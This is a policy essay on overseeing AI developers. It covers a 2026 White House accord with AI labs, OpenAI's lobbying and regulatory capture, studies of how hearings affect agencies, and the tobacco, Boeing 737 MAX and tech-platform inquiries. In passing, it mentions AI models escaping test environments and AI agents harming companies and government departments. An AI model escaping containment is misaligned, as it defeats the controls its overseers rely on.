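Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, points out that the FTC confirmed its inquiry one day after the president had chosen a much gentler approach. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

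Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that nobody can enforce the accord, and he is right that it creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump implicitly conceded that it isn't legally binding when he called it "morally binding". A signatory can appoint a lenient auditor, ignore the auditor's findings, or withdraw when a competitor gets ahead.

Defenders of the accord reply that commitments companies keep now are worth more than a statute that may never pass. Six companies accepted outside auditors in one afternoon, while the FRONTIER Act had spent two months in committee. An accord is also easier to revise as the technology changes. These are real advantages, and experience with the accord could show Congress which controls are practical. But the companies agreed to it partly because it required little of them, and a president who wants to avoid legislation can cite it as proof that none is needed.

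The accord might be slightly more enforceable than Blumenthal suggests. A company that tells its customers it follows the accord when it doesn't may be deceiving them, and the FTC can act against deception. Enforcement would depend on how specific the promise was, and on whether the commission is willing to act against companies the president has praised, since he can dismiss its members. Congress could remove the uncertainty by writing the same three commitments into law, and signatories that already intended to keep them would lose very little.

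### OpenAI's advice and the risk of capture

OpenAI has offered Congress its own legislative blueprint. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This was a considerable change from March 2025, when the company asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had a suitable agreement with federal testers or had joined the EU's voluntary code for AI models.

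The breach of Hugging Face may have persuaded OpenAI that voluntary measures were not enough. The company may also have seen regulation coming and wanted one federal law it could help write instead of three state laws it could not. Both explanations fit the timing, and both could be true. Legislators need to judge whether the company's advice is good, whichever motive was stronger.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) defines capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Under this definition, someone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, show that the law departed from it, and show that the company caused the departure. Showing that a company supported a rule or profits from it is not enough, because a company may sincerely want a rule that also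 helps everyone else.

Legislators can benefit from separating a developer's technical knowledge from its policy preferences. OpenAI knows how long it takes to trace an alert to a particular training run, so its view on whether a 72-hour deadline is practical deserves attention, and a committee can check that view against Anthropic's or METR's. But OpenAI has no special knowledge of whether California should keep the power to regulate it, and it has a stake in the answer.

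Legislators can also consider who would bear the burden of a proposed rule. A developer's advice is more credible when it would burden the developer itself, as mandatory monitoring of its own internal models would. A request for licences that only three companies could afford would deserve suspicion, because the burden would fall mostly on future competitors. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on this test, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion. Pre-emption is the part that most clearly benefits large developers, so a committee should ask what they would accept in exchange for it.

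A blueprint is also only part of what a company tells Congress. Its lobbyists may support regulation in general while privately opposing each strong clause, and the blueprint would not show this. Committees could require companies to submit their proposed amendments in writing, then publish them beside the final text so that anyone could see which of OpenAI's changes clarified the bill and which weakened it.

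## What earlier investigations and measured studies show

Researchers have tried to measure whether hearings and reports change anything, but they have nearly always studied oversight of governments. The evidence on companies comes mostly from a few famous investigations, which are harder to learn from because many other events at the time may have caused the changes that followed.

### What agencies do after a hearing

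Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* is the most direct test of whether hearings change conduct. He collected 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies between 1991 and 2012, such as wasting money on a contract or missing the deadline for a rule. About 83 percent came from inspectors general, and the rest came from Government Accountability Office lists and critical newspaper editorials. He checked whether a committee held a hearing on each infraction within a year, and whether the same kind of complaint about that agency appeared in the year after that.

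A simple comparison would mislead, because committees do not choose their subjects at random and may prefer problems that are already in the news or that an agency can easily fix. Feinstein therefore paired each infraction that got a hearing with one from the same two-year Congress and subject area that didn't. The two were as similar as possible in nine other respects, including press attention and the politics of the agency and the committee.

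Complaints recurred 33.3 percent of the time after a hearing and 40.9 percent of the time without one, a relative reduction of 18.5 percent. If the hearings caused the whole difference, Congress would have to hold hearings on about 13 such problems to prevent one from recurring. The effect was similar under unified and divided government. For the most politically contested infractions, the estimated reduction was 14.6 percent, but this was too uncertain to rule out no effect. These infractions include agencies being too lenient with the industries they regulate, the failing that would matter most in an AI regulator.

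One of Feinstein's examples, involving three problems at the federal road safety agency, shows why he needed thousands of cases. Someone who knew about only one of the problems could conclude that hearings work, that they fail, or that they are unnecessary. In January 2002 an inspector general criticized the agency for not having built a system to track vehicle defects. A House panel took up the complaint the next month, and the agency finished the first phase of the system later that year. Members also complained about a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The agency issued a rule, but a court struck it down, and the agency was still writing a replacement more than two years later. Meanwhile it fixed the third problem, a lack of peer review among its analysts, which no legislator had raised.

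Matching can account only for differences a researcher can measure. For example, Feinstein admits that he could not measure how much an issue mattered to donors. He also counted new complaints, which are an imperfect measure of conduct because a complaint can disappear when officials hide the problem better.

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, by Pamela Ban and Seth Hill, uses a more precise measure, the amount of improper payments. These are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and they came to $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. Both parties want fewer of them, so there is no dispute about what counts as success. Ban and Hill used data from 2000 to 2021 to compare agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with agencies whose officials had not.

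Ban and Hill found that the share of payments that were improper fell by about 0.1 percentage points per year after a hearing, or 0.17 points when they looked at individual programmes. At the second rate, a typical programme would need about six years to improve by one point, and the average rate of improper payments in 2021 was 5.9 percent. The effect is also uncertain. When Ban and Hill switched to a method that avoids a known bias in comparing agencies that had hearings at different times, they found no substantial effect, though the estimate was imprecise.

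Ban and Hill also noticed that programmes' reported error rates seemed to rise in the year of the hearing, and they think officials had started looking harder for mistakes. The same could happen with AI incidents. If a developer reports twice as many escapes from test environments in the year after a hearing, its models may be getting worse, or its staff may have started counting them more thoroughly. To tell which, a committee would need to know how the company searches for incidents.

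### Approval ratings, recommendations and the quality of government

Congress may also influence an agency indirectly, by making its failures hurt the president politically. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) studied 3,507 hearings at which somebody alleged misconduct in the executive branch. They estimate that 20 extra days of these hearings in a month lower the president's approval by about 2.5 points, and their model implies that roughly half of that loss would remain four or five months later. Another 9,761 hearings with no explicit allegation had no measurable effect.

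Unpopular presidents attract more investigations, so low popularity could be a cause of investigations rather than a result. To deal with this, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days that Congress was in session, which affects how many hearings it can hold but should not affect the president's popularity directly. That assumption is open to question, because members who are in Washington to hold hearings can also attack the president in speeches and vote down his bills.

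An experiment avoids this problem. In April 2011, 1,167 adults read a mock news story about new environmental rules under President Obama. Among those who read only about the rules, 48 percent approved of his performance. Approval was 8 points lower among people who also read that a Democratic-controlled Senate committee was investigating whether his administration had abused its powers. It was 5.5 points lower when the committee was Republican-controlled, though the evidence for that drop is weaker. Approval was almost unchanged, at 47 percent, when "some political observers" made the same allegation.

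An official inquiry therefore seems to make a charge more damaging, perhaps especially when it comes from the president's own side. The participants were volunteers from an online marketplace, and their median age was 28. They answered right after reading, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with a company as the target. Such a test could show whether criticism from a legislator who usually defends AI developers hurts them more than criticism from an opponent.

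In Britain, Meghan Benton and Meg Russell tracked the recommendations of seven House of Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*, governments accepted about 40 percent of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. About a third of the calls for significant policy changes succeeded. Together, all select committees made around 1,450 recommendations a year, so if the same rate held across them, the government accepted about 580 a year.

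These figures probably overstate the committees' power, because some recommendations called for things ministers already planned to do. Around 40 percent of the recommendations called for only a small change or none, and a committee can raise its success rate by asking for less. The figures also leave out influence that Benton and Russell could not count, such as officials' fear of having to explain a decision to a committee.

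The broadest study, *Bringing the Legislature Back In* (Tusalem, 2021), compared 150 countries from 1996 to 2016 and found that those with stronger legislatures tended to have more effective government, better regulation, less corruption and a firmer rule of law. The pattern also held among developing countries alone. But good government may make it easier to build a strong legislature, and wealth or a long history of democracy could produce both. The study cannot show what would happen if a particular legislature gained a new power over companies.

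Feinstein's study of recurring complaints and Ban and Hill's study of improper payments come closest to measuring whether oversight changed conduct. Approval ratings measure pressure on a president, who may not respond to it. The British figures fall in between, because ministers implemented many recommendations, but there is no comparison group to show what they would have done anyway.

### How companies respond to scrutiny

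All of these studies concern governments. Congress has much less control over a company than over an agency, so an effect of 18.5 percent on agencies is weak evidence of how oversight would affect OpenAI.

The evidence on companies is thin. In a 1997 study, Kimberly Key examined the accounts of cable television companies from the years when Congress was considering whether to regulate their prices. She found signs that managers had used their accounting discretion to make profits look smaller, a response to scrutiny that did nothing for customers. Sara Fisher Ellison and Catherine Wolfram reported a more encouraging result in 2006. Pharmaceutical companies held back price increases during the debate over President Clinton's health reform in the early 1990s, and the companies most exposed to possible regulation were more likely to take steps to head it off. But they were worried about a law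 that might well pass, which is a much bigger threat than a day of hostile questions.

Researchers can use share prices to study hearings quickly. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market on the day of a hearing and attribute the remaining change to the news. On 10 April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg first testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, Facebook's shares rose 4.5 percent. They had fallen by about 15 percent since the scandal broke in mid-March. Investors had known for days that he would testify, so the rise probably means that the hearing went better than they had feared. It doesn't mean that scrutiny was good for Facebook, and it doesn't show how the company handled people's data afterwards.

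A hearing can also lead to an executive losing his job. In September 2016 two congressional committees questioned John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, after the bank's employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Between the two hearings the board took back $41 million of his pay, and he left within two weeks of the second. But regulators had fined the bank $185 million shortly before the first hearing, and its customers were furious, so Stumpf might have had to leave even without the hearings.

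There appears to be no study like Feinstein's that takes a large number of corporate failings and compares those Congress examined with similar ones it ignored. That leaves individual cases, and three of the best known are the tobacco hearings, the inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX, and the antitrust inquiry into large technology platforms.

### The tobacco hearings of 1994

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The photograph of them taking the oath became famous, but the subcommittee, chaired by the California Democrat Henry Waxman, learned more from other people than from the executives.

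At the hearing, members urged the head of Philip Morris to release Victor DeNoble, a former company scientist, from a confidentiality agreement, and he agreed. Two weeks later DeNoble testified that rats had pressed levers to give themselves nicotine, and that the company had stopped him from publishing this finding and closed his laboratory. Around the same time, thousands of pages that a paralegal had secretly copied from Brown & Williamson's files began to reach journalists and members of Congress. In a 1963 document among them, the company's general counsel called nicotine an addictive drug. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the copies back from Waxman and a colleague, but judges ruled that the Constitution protected the two members.

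Waxman's inquiry ended within a year because Republicans won the House that November. Thomas Bliley, whose Virginia district included Philip Morris factories, took over the parent committee and dropped the investigation. He later obtained about 39,000 industry documents, however, and published them in 1998. The Justice Department considered perjury charges against the seven executives but never brought any.

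Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes until 2009, fifteen years after the hearing. The FDA had claimed that authority in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Lawsuits changed tobacco companies' behaviour sooner. In November 1998 the largest manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards and stop using cartoon characters in advertisements.

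Mississippi filed the first state lawsuit less than six weeks after the hearing, but its lawyers had started planning the case in 1993. The FDA had also begun looking at nicotine before the executives testified, and the leaked papers would have reached the lawyers without Congress. The hearing probably helped by making the executives look dishonest to future jurors, but there is no good way to estimate how much of the $206 billion settlement was due to that.

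### The House inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee, chaired by the Oregon Democrat Peter DeFazio, investigated for 18 months. Its staff collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others, and interviewed about two dozen people.

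The documents revealed things that public testimony probably would not have. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The FAA relied on some Boeing employees to check the company's work on its behalf, and the committee found cases in which these employees knew about safety concerns but did not pass them on. AI developers that write and interpret their own safety tests put their staff in a similar position.

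The committee's Democratic staff published their report in September 2020. That December, 21 months after the second crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the agency more say over which company employees could act on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfered with those employees.

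The committee can take much less credit for the repair of the aircraft. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, following regulators in other countries, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing was losing billions of dollars and had to rewrite the software before airlines could fly the planes again. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, less than two months after he testified, but by then the grounding had lasted far longer than he had predicted. The committee can take more credit for the certification law, which addressed the weaknesses it had documented. It is hard to see who else would have pushed the law through so quickly.

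The law did not end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Congress had also weakened the law in December 2022 by exempting two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX from a deadline for modern cockpit alerts.

### The House inquiry into technology platforms

In June 2019 the House antitrust subcommittee, led by Rhode Island Democrat David Cicilline, began investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. It held seven hearings and gathered nearly 1.3 million documents, mostly by request. Jeff Bezos of Amazon agreed to testify only after members threatened to subpoena him, and in July 2020 he and the other three chief executives appeared together by video. The most damaging documents included 2012 emails in which Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram to neutralize a potential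 competitor.

The staff report, published in October 2020 after a 16-month investigation, ran to about 450 pages. Among other things, it proposed that Congress stop dominant platforms from owning businesses that compete with the platforms' customers. Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican on the subcommittee, accepted much of the report's account of the problem but not this remedy. The House Judiciary Committee approved six bills in June 2021. Two modest ones became law in December 2022, one raising the fees that companies pay to have large mergers reviewed and the other making it easier for states to keep antitrust lawsuits in the court of their choice. The four bills that would have changed how the platforms do business never reached a vote in the full House. The Senate's version of the best-known one also stalled, although a Senate committee had approved it 16 to 6.

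The Justice Department sued Google two weeks after the report, and the FTC sued Facebook in December 2020. But both agencies had opened their own investigations in 2019 and could demand documents without the subcommittee's help. The subcommittee may have had more influence through its staff. Lina Khan, one of its lawyers, became chair of the FTC in 2021, and the agency sued Amazon under her in 2023. A judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but another rejected the FTC's case against Facebook's parent company in November 2025.

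### What separates the three cases

Five conditions might explain why the Boeing inquiry led to a major law so much faster than the others.

| | Tobacco | Boeing | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible victims** | Millions of smokers, who fell ill over decades | 346 people in two crashes | Mostly competitors and small sellers |
| **Existing regulator** | None with settled authority over cigarettes | The FAA, which could ground aircraft | Two agencies that had to win in court |
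| **Internal documents** | Leaked at first, published by Congress later | About 600,000 pages | Nearly 1.3 million documents |
| **Agreement between parties** | Too little to pass a law | On the law, though not on the report | On much of the problem, but not on the main remedies |
| **Remedy ready to legislate** | Proposals without a majority | Changes to an existing certification system | Detailed bills within eight months of the report |
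| **Main law** | After 15 years | After 21 months | None |

Internal documents cannot explain why some of the three inquiries led to more legislation than others, because all three had plenty of them. The inquiry with the most documents produced the least legislation. Documents may still be necessary, since Waxman's subcommittee would have had little beyond seven denials without DeNoble and the leaked papers. But obtaining an AI developer's test logs does not guarantee that a law will follow.

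The outcome seems to depend on whether people can connect particular deaths to a particular company's decision. The number of victims does not explain it, since smoking was killing around 400,000 Americans a year in the early 1990s, according to government estimates, more than a thousand times as many as died in the two Boeing crashes. Relatives of the crash victims sat in the hearing room with photographs of the dead. Tobacco companies could argue that smokers had chosen to smoke, and most people who used Google or Amazon did not think of themselves as victims. AI agents have so far mainly harmed other companies and government departments, which makes developers' position more like the platforms' than Boeing's.

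A regulator's power to stop the product made the biggest difference to companies' conduct. Boeing had to fix its software before its aircraft could fly again, whatever Congress did. The tobacco companies and the platforms could keep selling during court fights that lasted years. Congress can still legislate where there is no regulator, as it did against Backpage, which no agency was supervising. The United States has no safety regulator that can take an AI model out of use as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, so a committee investigating a developer would have to apply much more of the pressure itself.

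Agreement between the parties fits the Boeing case well. Republicans on DeFazio's committee did not endorse his staff's report, but their leader, Sam Graves, co-sponsored the certification bill, so the parties did not need to agree about who was to blame. In the platform inquiry, agreement was not enough. Members of both parties voted for its main bills in committee, but party leaders were unwilling to give the bills time on the floor. Party labels are a poor guide to the tobacco case, because members of both parties from tobacco-growing states had defended the industry for decades.

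A ready remedy is not enough either, as the four platform bills show. The content of the remedy may matter more. The Boeing law gave an existing agency more information about and control over work it already supervised, and it let Boeing keep building and selling aircraft. The platform bills threatened how some of the world's richest companies made their money, so those companies had strong reason to oppose them. If this is right, a law requiring developers to report incidents should be easier to pass than one allowing regulators to block a release.

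A sixth condition, which the usual accounts of these cases tend to omit, is a must-pass bill to which the measure can be attached. The Boeing law and the two minor platform laws all passed as parts of enormous year-end spending bills that Congress had to pass to keep the government running. A modest measure with few opponents can pass this way without much floor time.

These three cases don't test the theory. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. Boeing had all five, so it can't show which of them mattered, or whether a law would still have passed with one missing. It is also easy to see agreement and readiness in a case once you know that a law passed. Someone filling in the table in early 2022, just after the Senate committee's vote, might well have marked the platform inquiry as likely to succeed.

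Famous cases are also unusual ones. People remember the tobacco hearings because of the photograph and what happened to the industry later, but they mostly forget hearings after which nothing happened, so investigations look more powerful than they are. Some effective inquiries never become famous, and overlooking them leads to the opposite mistake. Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators* describes one such inquiry, into the network that matches donated organs with patients in the United States. Senators recommended opening the network's work to more contractors, and a 2023 law adopted many of their recommendations. Experts had forecast that the changes would allow 28,000 more transplants a year, which would be worth checking against the actual numbers. The network also operates under a federal contract, which gave the government leverage that it lacks over most AI developers.

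A fairer sample would select inquiries regardless of their outcomes. For example, a researcher could list every investigation of a company that congressional committees opened in 2015, record what each one obtained and what the company was doing differently five years later, and compare these companies with similar ones that no committee had investigated. The work would be tedious because many of the inquiries would consist of a press release and a letter that the company barely answered.
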